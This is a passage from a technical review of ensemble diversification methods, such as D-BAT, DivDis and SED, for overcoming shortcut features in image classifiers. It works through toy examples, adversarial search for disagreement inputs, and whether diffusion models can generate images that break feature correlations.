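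Even for hue, the strength of the change matters. Hue is a position on a circle, with red at 0° and blue at 240°. Suppose the colour rule labels every other hue as red or blue, whichever is nearer. A random shift of up to 60° in either direction then never turns a red triangle into a conflict input. Shifts of up to 90° turn one image in six into a conflict input, and shifts of up to 180° turn half of them into conflict inputs. Random hue shifts therefore reach a maximum rate of one half, which suits DivDis. To reach the rate of 1 that suits D-BAT, engineers would have to swap red and blue deliberately.

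Anyone who chooses to vary hue has already guessed that colour is one of the competing features. If the shortcut were a drain in a chest X-ray, recolouring would create no inputs on which the features conflict. An engineer who is certain that colour is the shortcut hardly needs an ensemble, because it is simpler to recolour the training images, keep their labels and train one model.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) studies this direct route, using edits that change a suspected shortcut but preserve the label. When the method could choose from a library of the exact edits each benchmark needed, it did better on two benchmarks, including the water birds, than methods that use labels for the shortcut. When it had to generate the edits itself, it did worse than with the exact edits but still improved on ordinary training on five of six benchmarks.

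Disagreement training requires slightly less from engineers than the direct route, which labels the edited images. They must suspect that colour competes with another feature, but they do not have to decide which feature is the intended one until they select a model. Because the edited images have no labels, an edit that accidentally ruins the shape does not teach the model a wrong answer. On the direct route, such an edit can do serious damage. In one of Alavi's simulations, with a linear model and otherwise noiseless data, a single bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero.

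Both approaches can fail when there are several shortcuts. In Alavi's linear model, a prediction is correct if the combined strength of the intended feature and the shortcuts that point the right way exceeds that of the shortcuts that point the wrong way. If shape has a strength of 2, colour 1.5 and background 3, then on an image where only the background misleads, the total is $2+1.5-3=0.5$, and the model is right. Once recolouring removes colour's contribution, the total is $2-3=-1$, and the model is wrong. In the worst case, where both shortcuts mislead, recolouring raises the total from −2.5 to −1, but the model is still wrong. Recoloured images in a disagreement loss have a related weakness. They keep the original background, so a second model can contradict the colour model by following the background and never learn shape.

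### Disagreeing on shuffled images

Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, trained ten output heads on a shared network to give different predictions on augmented images. They made these images by cutting training images into patches and shuffling them, which destroys shapes. The training set mixed clear handwritten digits with deliberately ambiguous ones. They tested whether disagreement among the heads could be used to distinguish unfamiliar images from the ambiguous digits, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

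Without a disagreement term, the heads scored 96.2. Training them to disagree on the training images lowered the score to 95.4. Using shuffled patches instead raised it to between 97.7 and 99.1, depending on the patch setting, and using real images from a related set of handwritten characters raised it to 99.5. For uncertainty, a crude augmentation therefore worked nearly as well as real outside data.

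Steger and colleagues argue that shuffling also discourages reliance on spurious features, because the features that survive it don't define the object. That holds if shape is the intended feature and the shortcut is something like colour or texture. In the coloured-shapes case, a shuffled red triangle is still red, so the loss pushes a second model away from answering by colour. But the second model could also satisfy the loss by reversing the colour rule only on shuffled images, as was possible for D-BAT with the frogs and cats. We can't tell from the digit scores whether this happened.

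A different technique gives each ensemble member its own augmentations. In *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, Stickland and Murray (2020) trained four members on copies of the same images, with a different severity of augmentation for each member. They used no disagreement loss, and every copy kept its original label. On corrupted photographs, the members' confidence matched their accuracy better than when all four had the same severity, but the error rate showed no clear trend. Varying the hue augmentation between members could produce a colour model and a shape model, since a member that sees every hue with the right label has to use shape. But that difference would come from the labels rather than from a disagreement loss, and the engineer would again have to choose hue in advance.

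### Disagreeing on hard training examples

Rubinstein and colleagues wanted a method for ImageNet that needs no outside data and no guess about the shortcut. Scalable Ensemble Diversification, or SED, applies D-BAT's disagreement loss to the training images and gives image $n$ the weight

$$\alpha_n=\frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}},$$

where $\ell_n$ is the loss of the averaged ensemble on that image and $\bar\ell$ is the mean loss over the batch. Take four images with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7. The mean is 1, so the weights equal the losses, and the disagreement term falls almost entirely on the last image. Early in training all losses are higher. If each were twice as large, the squared mean would be four times as large and every weight would be halved. The method therefore holds back until the ensemble is good enough for its errors to mean something. The weights count as constants when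 the networks update, so the networks can't reduce the loss by changing them.

SED also saves computing time by comparing only two randomly chosen models for each batch. In the main experiments, Rubinstein and colleagues trained only the last two layers of each model on top of a large pretrained network.

Hard training examples can include conflict inputs only if the correlation is incomplete, because a small or faint red triangle is still a red triangle. In ImageNet, many examples are hard for reasons other than a conflict between features. In slides from 2025, Rubinstein and colleagues describe the images that models tend to disagree on as fitting several labels, belonging to a subclass of another label or being easy to confuse. One example in the paper is a drawing labelled "cowboy hat" that could equally be labelled "comic book", so two models can label it differently even if they use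 the same features.

Still, SED's main results are good. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool standard networks, the averaged predictions of five SED models were 43.0% accurate. A single model scored 37.9%, and an ensemble whose members had different training settings scored 39.9%. With 50 models, SED reached 50.6% and the ensemble with varied settings reached 42.5%.

### What did the hard examples contribute?

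SED changes both the images on which models disagree and the number of models compared per batch. An ablation by Rubinstein and colleagues varies the number of models and keeps the images the same. Its SED runs are separate from the headline run, so the SED figure is 42.4% rather than 43.0%. ImageNet-R consists of drawings and other renderings of ImageNet objects.

| Five models, averaged | Models compared per batch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
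|---|---|---|---|
| SED, hard training examples | 2 | 42.4% | 48.1% |
| SED, hard training examples | 3 | 41.4% | 47.4% |
| SED, hard training examples | 4 | 40.3% | 46.8% |
| SED, hard training examples | all 5 | 37.6% | 44.9% |
| D-BAT loss on ImageNet-A images | all 5 | 37.8% | 45.2% |
| One model | none | 37.9% | 44.7% |

When all pairs of models are compared, ensembles that use hard examples do about as well as those that use real outside images, and neither kind does noticeably better than a single model. The ensembles in the D-BAT row gained nothing on ImageNet-A, even though they were trained to disagree on its unlabelled test images. Nearly all of SED's accuracy advantage appears only as fewer models are compared.

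So the random pairing, which was meant to save time, seems to matter more than the hard examples. Rubinstein and colleagues remark that it sometimes creates diversity and improves performance even without a disagreement term. They don't give figures for that setting or for random pairs combined with outside images, and those two runs would settle which matters more. Random pairing may create diversity because only the chosen pair learns from a given batch, in which case each of five models would train on a different 40% of the batches.

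Two further tests support the same conclusion. Replacing the changing weights with a fixed list of 18,002 images on which the pretrained network had low confidence gave the same 42.4% on ImageNet-A. With a smaller pretrained network, ResNet-18, SED was at most 0.1 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary ensemble on any test set, so random pairing doesn't always help either.

Hard examples did help with recognising unusual images. With all pairs compared, SED scored 0.711 at telling lightly corrupted photographs from clean ones, where 0.5 is guessing, and D-BAT with outside images scored 0.599. But the SED ensemble that was best at detecting corruption was worthless as a set of candidate hypotheses. It had reached maximal diversity, with its five models giving five different labels to practically every image, including ordinary validation photographs. At most one of those labels could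 be right, and the ensemble's accuracy on ordinary photographs was 1.0%. It could still detect corruption because its predictions were spread slightly further on corrupted images than on clean ones.

The water-bird photographs provide better evidence for hard examples. Rubinstein and colleagues trained four models on them without random pairing, so random pairing can't explain the result. They report accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it was lowest.

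| Method | Images used for disagreement | Best single model | Averaged ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| D-BAT | validation set | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| DivDis | validation set | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| SED | training set | 83.5% | 80.6% |

SED's best model gained seven points over ordinary training without any outside images. However, the standard version of this dataset contains a few birds on the wrong background, and those are the hard examples for a model that relies on backgrounds. SED may have worked here by picking out these conflict inputs from the training set, much as reweighting methods do.

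### Better accuracy without the intended feature

SED's ImageNet gains appear when the models' predictions or weights are averaged, but its best single model is only about as good as the best one from an ordinary ensemble with varied settings. If one SED model had learned the intended feature and dropped the shortcuts, it should have done better than that.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, explain how averaging can help when no member has done so. Their example has three classes. In training, camels are brown and stand on sand, cows are spotted and stand on grass, and dogs are black and stand on floors. One model uses body shape and background, and another uses body shape and fur. Both then see a brown dog on grass:

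| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background model | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur model | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models are wrong, but their averaged prediction is right. Each still relies on its shortcut, but the shortcuts lead to different wrong animals, so averaging dilutes the errors.

The same happens with more features. Suppose a model uses two reliable features and three shortcuts, and each shortcut has a 30% chance of pointing to one particular wrong class. Ties aside, the model picks that class when all three shortcuts point to it, which has a 2.7% chance of happening. If the model is averaged with a second one that uses two other reliable features and three other shortcuts, at least five of the six shortcuts must point to the wrong class, and the chance falls to about 1.1%.

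Lin and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits surrounded by 32 colour patches, each of which predicted the digit perfectly in training. They trained two networks from different random starts with no disagreement loss. When each patch had a 70% chance of losing its link to the digit, the networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and averaging them gave 78.6%. Shah and colleagues had similarly suspected that ensembles often improve by pooling simple, noisy features such as colour and texture rather than by learning complex ones such as shape.

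An ensemble can therefore score higher on ImageNet-A even if every member still uses shortcuts. Showing that a member learned the intended feature requires scoring each member separately on images where that feature conflicts with the shortcut. The water-bird result comes closer to that standard than the ImageNet results because it measures performance on the worst combination of bird and background, and because the best single model also improved.

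Dilution also requires several shortcuts. When Lin and colleagues replaced the 32 patches with a single colour, averaging brought little gain because both networks had learned the same shortcut.

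## Can adversarial search find useful disagreement points?

A random image rarely falls where a colour model and a shape model would differ, and if the correlation is complete, a training image never does. A computer can also search for such points. Pagliardini and colleagues describe a search that needs no extra data. It starts from a training input $x$ and looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes two models agree as little as possible:

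$$\delta^\star\in\arg\min_{\|\delta\|<\epsilon}\;-\log\left(p_1^{(0)}p_2^{(1)}+p_1^{(1)}p_2^{(0)}\right).$$

The probabilities are those that the two models give to each label on the changed input $x+\delta$. The expression is D-BAT's disagreement loss, but here the models stay fixed and the input changes. The radius $\epsilon$ limits how far the input may move. Projected gradient descent, a standard way to craft inputs that fool a classifier, can solve this approximately. Inside D-BAT's training loop it works like this:

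1. Take a labelled training input and calculate how the disagreement loss would change if each of its values rose or fell slightly.
2. Move all the values a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the total change now exceeds $\epsilon$, shrink it back to the limit. Repeat this several times.
3. Use the result as an extra input and update the second model with D-BAT's usual loss.
4. Search again for the next batch, because the second model has changed.

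Pagliardini and colleagues used the search on a toy problem with two-dimensional inputs. Either a single vertical line or a more complicated boundary made of horizontal lines can separate the two classes. The first model learned the vertical line. The second, which had only the perturbed training points to disagree on, learned the complicated boundary, as intended.

They also say the search does not work for deep networks with complex, high-dimensional inputs. Such networks are so sensitive to tiny changes that a perturbation that maximises disagreement is usually easy to find.

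### Why the search works in two dimensions

In a small linear example, two models can disagree only if the input changes in a meaningful way. Let an input be two numbers, colour $c$ (−1 for blue, 1 for red) and shape $s$ (−1 for square, 1 for triangle). The first model outputs 1 when $c>0$. The second, which is early in its training, outputs 1 when $c+s>0$. Both classify red triangles and blue squares correctly.

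Starting from the red triangle at $(1,1)$, the nearest inputs on which the models differ lie just beyond $(0,1)$, so the search has to move the colour about halfway to blue. It finds no disagreement with a radius of 0.5, but with a radius of 1.5 it can reach the conflict input $(-0.5,1)$, a bluish triangle. The first model outputs 0 there, so the disagreement loss pushes the second towards 1. If the second model's score is $ac+bs$, it equals $-0.5a+b$ at this point, so the update raises $b$, the weight on shape, and lowers $a$, the weight on colour.

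Even here, the second model must already differ slightly from the first for the search to work. If it were an exact copy, the search would stop on the colour boundary, where the first model gives each label a probability of one half. The sum inside the logarithm would then be one half whatever the second model predicted, so the second model would learn nothing from the update. Random starting weights usually provide this small difference.

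### Why it fails on images

A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, each scaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose the first model computes a score from the average colour and assigns label 1 to any positive score. A slightly muted red triangle scores 2. The second model computes the same score, then adds every value multiplied by a weight of either 0.05 or -0.05, with the signs arranged in a checkerboard pattern. On ordinary images neighbouring values are nearly equal, so the added terms nearly cancel and the two models give the same answers.

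Now change every value by 4/255 of its range, each in the direction that lowers the second model's score. The score falls by

$$3072\times0.05\times\tfrac{4}{255}\approx2.4,$$

which takes it from 2 to about −0.4 and reverses the answer. The average colour has not changed, so the first model still answers 1. A person would still see a red triangle.

The search has found a disagreement, but not on a conflict input. In the next update, the disagreement loss rewards the second model for answering 0 on this image. The labels on ordinary red triangles prevent it from answering 0 to red triangles in general, so the easiest change is to strengthen the checkerboard weights. This lowers the loss, but the second model still uses colour for every natural image.

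Both models in this example are linear, so the trouble comes from the number of input values as well as the depth of the network. In the two-number example, every direction the search could move in changed colour or shape, but very few of the 3,072 directions here do.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, describe the same problem in a related method. They train several models at once and penalise each pair by

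$$\cos^2\big(\nabla_x f_1(x),\nabla_x f_2(x)\big),$$

where the gradient $\nabla_x f$ gives the direction in which a small change to the input affects a model's output most. The penalty is zero when the two directions are at right angles, so that the models respond to different small changes. But the number of models that can satisfy it grows exponentially with the number of input values, and some of them make identical predictions on every natural image.

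To fix this, Teney and colleagues add a second penalty on any model whose gradient points away from natural images. To calculate it, they first learn what natural images look like from unlabelled examples, which ideally include the kind of data expected in deployment. The resulting ensemble does respond to realistic changes, but training it again requires the extra data that the search was meant to make unnecessary.

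### Searching for agreement instead

D-BAT's search has another weakness. The search and the training step both lower the same loss, so the second model mostly receives inputs on which it already disagrees with the first, where it has little left to learn. MOD-Adv, the adversarial variant of the method that spreads an ensemble's predictions over random inputs, searches in the opposite direction. Its goal is

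$$\max_\theta\min_x\sigma^2_{\text{mod}}(x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of all the networks and $\sigma^2_{\text{mod}}$ is the variance of their predictions. Jain and colleagues approximate this by moving each random input one gradient step towards lower variance before they train the networks to differ there. The search thus looks for places where the ensemble is overconfident. The extra step can double the computing time, and they used it only for regression with continuous inputs.

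On the nine tabular datasets, MOD-Adv had the best average rank of seven methods for predictions on the held-back test groups, but its lead was very small. Ranking the published scores puts it about level with MOD-in, which uses no search. MOD-Adv also came last on two of the datasets. On photographs of the oldest people, MOD-Adv's negative log-likelihood was 1.155, slightly worse than plain MOD's. One step of search therefore gave no clear benefit over random images, although both beat the ordinary ensemble.

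Searching for inputs on which the models agree would not fix D-BAT's search around training points. Near a red triangle, the models agree most on other red triangles, where they must agree to fit the training labels. MOD-Adv avoids this problem by starting from random points, but for image data, random points are noise.

### Searching among realistic images

One way to avoid meaningless pixel changes is to restrict the search to realistic images. An image generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. The search can change those numbers instead of the pixels, so every candidate is an image the generator can produce.

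Vision researchers already search for images that divide models, though for a different purpose. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, wanted to know which neural networks recognise images most as people do. Ordinary test images could not settle this because accurate networks mostly agree on them. They therefore looked for images with a high value of

$$\min\{p_A(y_a\mid x),\,p_B(y_b\mid x)\},$$

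which is high only when model A is confident of one label and model B of another. In practice they used a version that also works when a model can assign several labels at once.

Their search started from noise and used no generator. For pairs of ordinary handwritten-digit classifiers, it produced images that were meaningless to people, even when one network had also been trained on many images without digits. The images were almost always recognisable digits when one of the two models was generative, meaning that it had learned what each digit looks like and not only how to tell digits apart. Disagreement training normally uses ordinary classifiers for both models, which is the unfavourable case.

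A diffusion model can keep the images realistic. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) searched over the starting noise and text instructions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for images that one classifier gives a high probability of a chosen label and another gives a low probability. It compared a standard network with one trained to resist small perturbations. The search kept each object's shape but gave it smooth, cartoon-like surfaces with little texture. The resistant network became more confident, while the standard one gave the correct label no confidence. These images are close to true conflict inputs, because the object's shape no longer appears with its usual texture.

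The same search found mistakes in CLIP, a model that labels images by comparing them with text. CLIP labelled a spoon on a wooden table as a "wooden spoon" and a stone bridge as a "steel arch bridge". Augustin and colleagues then found real photographs that caused the same errors, so the errors were not artefacts of image generation.

However, realistic images do not guarantee a meaningful disagreement. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) searched the latent space of BigGAN, an earlier kind of image generator, for images that pairs of ImageNet classifiers label differently. All four classifiers had been trained against perturbations of up to 4/255, the same size as in the checkerboard example. The search produced 1,008 images, and ten people chose between the two competing labels for each.

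People largely agreed with one another, and the majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's choice about 86% of the time. On the images designed to make it disagree with another classifier, each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because the two classifiers gave opposite answers and exactly one of them had to match. But a classifier that classified images the way people do would have scored well above 50%, and none did.

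The same four classifiers did much better on images designed to divide two others, matching people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Many of the errors were therefore peculiar to the classifier the search had targeted. If the images had mainly set one widely used feature against another, we would expect more of the other classifiers to make the same mistakes. Reznik and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the disagreement is model-specific. Such quirks are of little use for disagreement training, since a second model could acquire one and still classify by colour.

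The outcomes may differ because of how different the models were before the search. Augustin and colleagues compared networks that had already learned to rely on different features, and the search revealed that difference. In D-BAT, the second model has yet to learn a different feature. Golan and colleagues point out that no controversial image exists if two models give every possible image the same label. If both models use colour, a search restricted to realistic images may find only quirks or nothing.

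### Did anyone train on the images they found?

These three searches only compared finished models and did not train an ensemble to disagree on the images they found. The same is true of *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), which used sets of generated faces to distinguish between six models of how similar two faces look.

Some related work did train on such images, but with labels. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) steered a diffusion model towards digits that one classifier labels as, say, a 3 and another as a 7. After unreliable participants were excluded, 246 people had labelled 19,943 images. Fine-tuning on these labels raised the classifiers' accuracy at predicting people's answers by about 20 percentage points. The aim was to match people, including differences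 between individuals, and any diversity among the resulting models came from the labels. Many of the images were also ambiguous to people. A digit halfway between 3 and 7 is a hard example, but not because the intended feature and a shortcut point to different answers.

*High-contrast "gaudy" images improve the training of deep neural network models* (Cowley and Pillow, 2020) comes closer to the full loop of search, update and repeat. Cowley and Pillow trained an ensemble to predict the responses of simulated visual neurons. In each of 30 sessions, one version of their method used a generator to create images on which the ensemble disagreed most, obtained the correct responses, and trained every member on them. This is active learning, which uses disagreement to choose what to label next and then trains the disagreement away. The search was unnecessary even for that purpose, because photographs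 with every colour value pushed to its minimum or maximum worked as well or better.

Another group of methods searches for inputs on which a single model is unsure, then trains on them with the original labels. In *Increasing the Classification Margin with Uncertainty Driven Perturbations*, Pagliardini, Manunza and colleagues (2022) move training points towards the model's decision boundary, where its uncertainty peaks. On a two-dimensional problem like D-BAT's, ordinary training relied on one coordinate, while this method produced a boundary far from both classes. They prove that the method finds the boundary with the widest margin in a simple linear case. It produces only one model, which uses more of the available features, so there is no second hypothesis to choose from.

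Darlow, Jastrzębski and Storkey (2020), in *Latent Adversarial Debiasing*, search in a latent space instead, and their method works even when the correlation is complete. They train a simple classifier on the latent vectors, assuming it picks up the shortcut. They then change each vector until this classifier's prediction is as uncertain as possible, turn the vector back into an image, and train a new classifier on these images with their original labels. They report gains of 76% on digits with coloured backgrounds, 35% on coloured digits and 8% on corrupted photographs. The gain is smaller for coloured digits than for coloured backgrounds, perhaps because the colour appears only where the digit is, which makes colour and shape harder to separate.

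This is the strongest evidence that a search through realistic images can help a model abandon a shortcut, but the result depends on the labels. Ideally the search changes a red triangle's colour until it favours neither label. A colour model then gives each label a probability of one half, so D-BAT's loss is $\ln 2$ whatever the second model predicts, just as on the colour boundary in the linear example. For D-BAT to use the image without a label, the search would have to continue until the triangle was clearly blue.

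## How can a diffusion model break a correlation it was trained on?

A diffusion model generates a complete new image from pure noise, whereas adversarial search modifies an existing input. DiffDiv, the method of Scimeca and colleagues, trains the diffusion model on the same correlated images as the classifiers, so it needs no outside data. If those images show only red triangles and blue squares, the model must still produce some blue triangles to be useful.

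### How a diffusion model makes an image

Training teaches a network to remove noise. The engineers take a training image $x$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t=\alpha_t x+\sigma_t\epsilon.$$

The number $t$ runs from 0 to 1 and sets the amount of noise. In DiffDiv $\alpha_t=\cos(\pi t/2)$, and the usual partner for this choice is $\sigma_t=\sin(\pi t/2)$. At $t=0$ the image is clean, at $t=0.5$ image and noise have equal weight, and at $t=1$ only noise remains. The network receives $z_t$ and $t$ and outputs a guess $\hat x$ of the clean image. Training minimises

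$$\Big(1+\frac{\alpha_t^2}{\sigma_t^2}\Big)\,\|x-\hat x\|^2$$

over many images and noise levels.

To make a new image, the computer draws pure noise and repeats three steps:

1. The network guesses the clean image $\hat x$.
2. The computer works out what noise that guess implies, $\hat\epsilon=(z_t-\alpha_t\hat x)/\sigma_t$.
3. It mixes the two again at a slightly lower noise level $s$, giving $z_s=\alpha_s\hat x+\sigma_s\hat\epsilon$.

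The early estimates of the image are blurry because almost any image could be under that much noise, and they sharpen as the noise falls. DiffDiv's generators are unconditional, meaning they take no label or text as input, so a user can't request a specific image such as a blue triangle.

### Why a perfect fit would produce no conflict inputs

The guess with the lowest squared error is a weighted average of the training images $x_i$,

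$$\hat x^\star(z)=\sum_i w_i(z)\,x_i,\qquad w_i(z)\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|z-\alpha_t x_i\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\Big),$$

where each weight is the probability that the noisy image $z$ came from that training image. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain where sampling with this ideal denoiser leads. The closer the noisy image gets to one training image, the larger that image's weight becomes, and the more strongly the next guess pulls towards it. The process ends on an exact copy.

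A generator could also fit the wider population the training set was sampled from. It would then produce red triangles in sizes and positions that no training image shows, but if colour and shape always go together in that population, it would never produce a blue triangle. DiffDiv needs a generator that fits imperfectly, so that it produces realistic colours and shapes without firmly linking the two.

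The two-number version of the example shows the difference. The training data contain only the red triangle at $(1,1)$ and the blue square at $(-1,-1)$. If $c$ and $s$ are the noisy values of colour and shape, the ideal guess is the same for both features:

$$\hat c=\hat s=\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\alpha_t(c+s)}{\sigma_t^2}\Big).$$

Suppose $\alpha_t/\sigma_t^2 = 1$ and the noisy point is $(0.9,-0.3)$. The two values sum to 0.6, so both estimates are 0.54 and the sample moves towards a red triangle. If the network instead estimates each feature from its own noisy value alone, the colour estimate is 0.72, the shape estimate is −0.29, and the sample moves towards a red square, which is a conflict input. Random noise gives the two values opposite signs half the time, so this generator would reach a conflict rate of 0.5, the rate that suits DivDis when labels are balanced.

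### Three phases of training

Scimeca and colleagues tested whether real generators behave at all like this. They used three datasets and kept only images that left the chosen features perfectly correlated. ColorDSprites contains simple coloured shapes, such as hearts and squares, that vary in colour, orientation, scale and shape. Each feature has three groups, so the training images cover three of 81 possible combinations. UTKFace contains photographs of faces, divided into two groups each by age, ethnicity and gender, so the training images cover two of eight combinations. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities.

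The generators were small U-Nets, a common type of image network that shrinks an image and then enlarges it. Scimeca and colleagues drew samples after different amounts of training, up to 1,200 epochs (passes through the training set). They generated about 100,000 images and did not remove the bad ones.

To count new combinations, the researchers trained a separate classifier on the full ColorDSprites data, nearly 2.9 million images covering every combination of features. This classifier assigned each generated image to a group for colour, orientation, scale and shape. An image counted as new if its four groups matched none of the three training combinations. The researchers used the classifier only to analyse the generator, since a developer who had the full data would not need generated images.

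The counts fell into three phases:

- In the "burn-in" phase, many images counted as new, but they were of poor quality.
- In the "originative" phase, fewer images counted as new, but they looked like the real data. After 25 epochs the ColorDSprites generator drew green hearts and green squares, which its training set lacked.
- In the "exact" phase, the images were nearly perfect and new combinations became much rarer.

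The high count during burn-in is not evidence of recombination. The classifier cannot reject an image, so it assigns a colour, an orientation, a scale and a shape even to a shapeless smear. If those four labels were random, 78 of every 81 images, or 96%, would count as new. The same weakness could inflate the count somewhat in the originative phase, when some images are probably still malformed.

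The count covers only ColorDSprites. For the faces there are examples, such as girls generated by a model trained on data in which all the children were boys, but the boundaries of the originative phase seem to be based on how much the ensembles trained on the samples disagreed.

| Dataset | Training images | Originative phase (epochs) | Images processed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorDSprites | 34,998 | 10–100 | 0.35–3.5 million |
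| UTKFace | 1,634 | 450–800 | 0.7–1.3 million |
| CelebA | 2,914 | 1,000–1,200 | 2.9–3.5 million |

Scimeca and colleagues say the face generator needs longer training to model its data properly. The last column, which gives epochs multiplied by training images, suggests that much of the gap comes from dataset size. An epoch of ColorDSprites contains about 21 times as many images as one of UTKFace, and the two phases overlap when measured by the number of images processed.

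### Do other diffusion models break complete correlations?

The most closely comparable study, *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (2025), suggests the opposite. Han, Han and colleagues also trained unconditional U-Net generators on small synthetic images that always followed a rule. In one task, the sun and the shadow of a pole were always on opposite sides of the pole. In another, the upper of two squares was always smaller than the lower one. They generated 2,000 images per task and checked automatically whether the images followed the rules.

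Across four tasks, they found only one violation of these coarse rules. The generators did much worse on exact rules, such as one requiring the lower square to be exactly 1.5 times as wide as the upper one. A link between colour and shape is a coarse rule, so this result suggests that a generator would preserve it.

Both findings can be right. Han and colleagues appear to have tested finished models, which would correspond to the exact phase, while DiffDiv's new combinations come from generators stopped earlier. Han and colleagues also excluded the 25% to 42% of images in each task that lacked a required element, such as the shadow. They found one violation in about 5,250 usable images, but some of the excluded images may also have broken the rule.

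Most research on new combinations uses conditional models, which take the desired features as input, and trains them on data that contain counterexamples to the correlation. In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) trained generators to draw a requested digit in a requested colour. When the training set included every pairing, 99.98% of the images matched the request, compared with 33.1% when it included only some pairings. They conclude that diffusion models reproduce the dependencies in their data and have no built-in tendency to recombine features. They add a loss term that pushes the features towards independence, but this method assumes that each training combination has a neighbour that differs in only one feature. A complete correlation violates this assumption because its combinations, such as red triangles and blue squares, differ in both features.

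Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, measured how many counterexamples a diffusion model needs. They trained generators on about 15,000 images of coloured shapes and varied the average number of colours in which each shape appeared. Accuracy on combinations missing from the training set was near 40% with two colours per shape, 59% to 100% with four, and 100% with six or more. Adding images of combinations already in the training set gave no consistent benefit. They did not test one colour per shape, which would be a complete correlation, but the trend suggests that accuracy would be poor.

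Whether a diffusion model can break a correlation also depends on the features involved. Sethi and colleagues found that models trained on a quarter of the combinations produced the right colour 97% of the time, and the right position almost always, when generating new pairings of colour and position. For new pairings of shape and position, the models produced the right shape only 13% of the time.

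*Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (2025) reports a success with fewer combinations. Its generator drew circles that were red or blue and large or small, on a light or dark background. It trained on four of the eight combinations and then drew the other four well. But the four training combinations were a base image type and three variants that each changed one feature. The training set therefore contained three of the four pairings of any two features, so no two features were perfectly correlated. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) likewise recovered unseen coloured digits from a generator trained on 120 of 160 combinations.

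| Study | Takes requests? | Counterexamples in training? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scimeca and colleagues | no | none | recognisable new combinations partway through training, few later |
| Han and colleagues | no | none | one broken coarse rule in about 5,250 usable images |
| Gaudi and colleagues | yes | some | 33% of requests met |
| Sethi and colleagues | yes | some | about 40% to 100% of new combinations correct |
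| *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* | yes | some | all four missing combinations drawn well |

The conditional studies also set a higher standard than DiffDiv has to meet. By that standard, a text-to-image model that draws a blue triangle in only one of ten attempts has failed. But in disagreement training, the same model would still produce a conflict rate of 0.1, which is low but enough for a method such as ACE.

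### Why might features recombine?

Scimeca and colleagues do not establish the mechanism. One candidate is local denoising, in which the network estimates each part of an image from nearby pixels. Kamb and Ganguli illustrate it with a training set of two images, one all black and one all white, so every pair of pixels is perfectly correlated. The ideal denoiser can produce only those two images. If each pixel's estimate depends only on the 3-by-3 patch around it, distant regions become black or white independently, and the generator produces an enormous number of mixed patterns. The only remaining constraint is that each pixel matches the majority of its patch.

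This theory predicts the output of trained networks well. Kamb and Ganguli derived formulas for the best possible local denoiser and compared its output with that of trained convolutional generators started from the same noise. On four image datasets, the median $r^2$, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was between 0.94 and 0.96. It fell to 0.77 for a network with attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image. Local denoising also explains errors such as trousers with three legs, because each region can turn into a leg without information about the others.

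Bradley (2025) tested the idea in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*. One of her generators, trained on scenes with one to three objects, could not handle requests for more than two locations. She changed the network so that each pixel depended only on nearby pixels and nearby requested locations. Trained on the same images, the changed network handled up to nine locations. The experiment concerns the number of objects rather than correlated features, but it shows that locality can cause recombination.

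Locality explains some new combinations of features better than others. A bird and its background occupy different parts of the image, so local predictions could easily mix them. Colour and shape are harder to separate because they occupy the same pixels. For example, a small patch from the edge of a red triangle contains both the red and the slanted line. If no training patch contains a slanted blue edge, a mosaic of training patches could at best approximate that edge with a staircase pattern. Locality therefore accounts less well for the green hearts that are among DiffDiv's clearest examples.

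Bradley's theory extends from pixels to internal features, where a network might process style separately from content even though both affect the same pixels. She found quantitative evidence of this in SDXL, a large text-to-image model. But SDXL learned from a huge and varied collection of images, so this is weak evidence about a small generator trained only on images where the features always occur together.

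Another difficulty is that a U-Net can use the whole image. Kamb and Ganguli found that the region influencing each pixel starts large and shrinks during sampling, so a generator can use information from across the image to set the broad layout. Han and colleagues' U-Nets almost always kept the sun and the shadow on opposite sides, which a strictly local denoiser would often fail to do.

### Learning the features before the link

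A generator may also learn what each feature looks like before it learns which features go together. A short calculation makes this plausible. Suppose a shape covers 300 pixels, each 1 if red and −1 if blue, and the noise is ten times as strong as the image, which happens at $t\approx0.94$. Averaging the 300 noisy pixels still gives the right colour about 96% of the time. At lower noise levels the colour is even clearer, and knowing the shape barely improves the guess. Learning the link between colour and shape therefore reduces the training loss mainly at the highest noise levels. The loss also gives those levels little weight, since an error of the same size counts about 40 times as much at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.94$.

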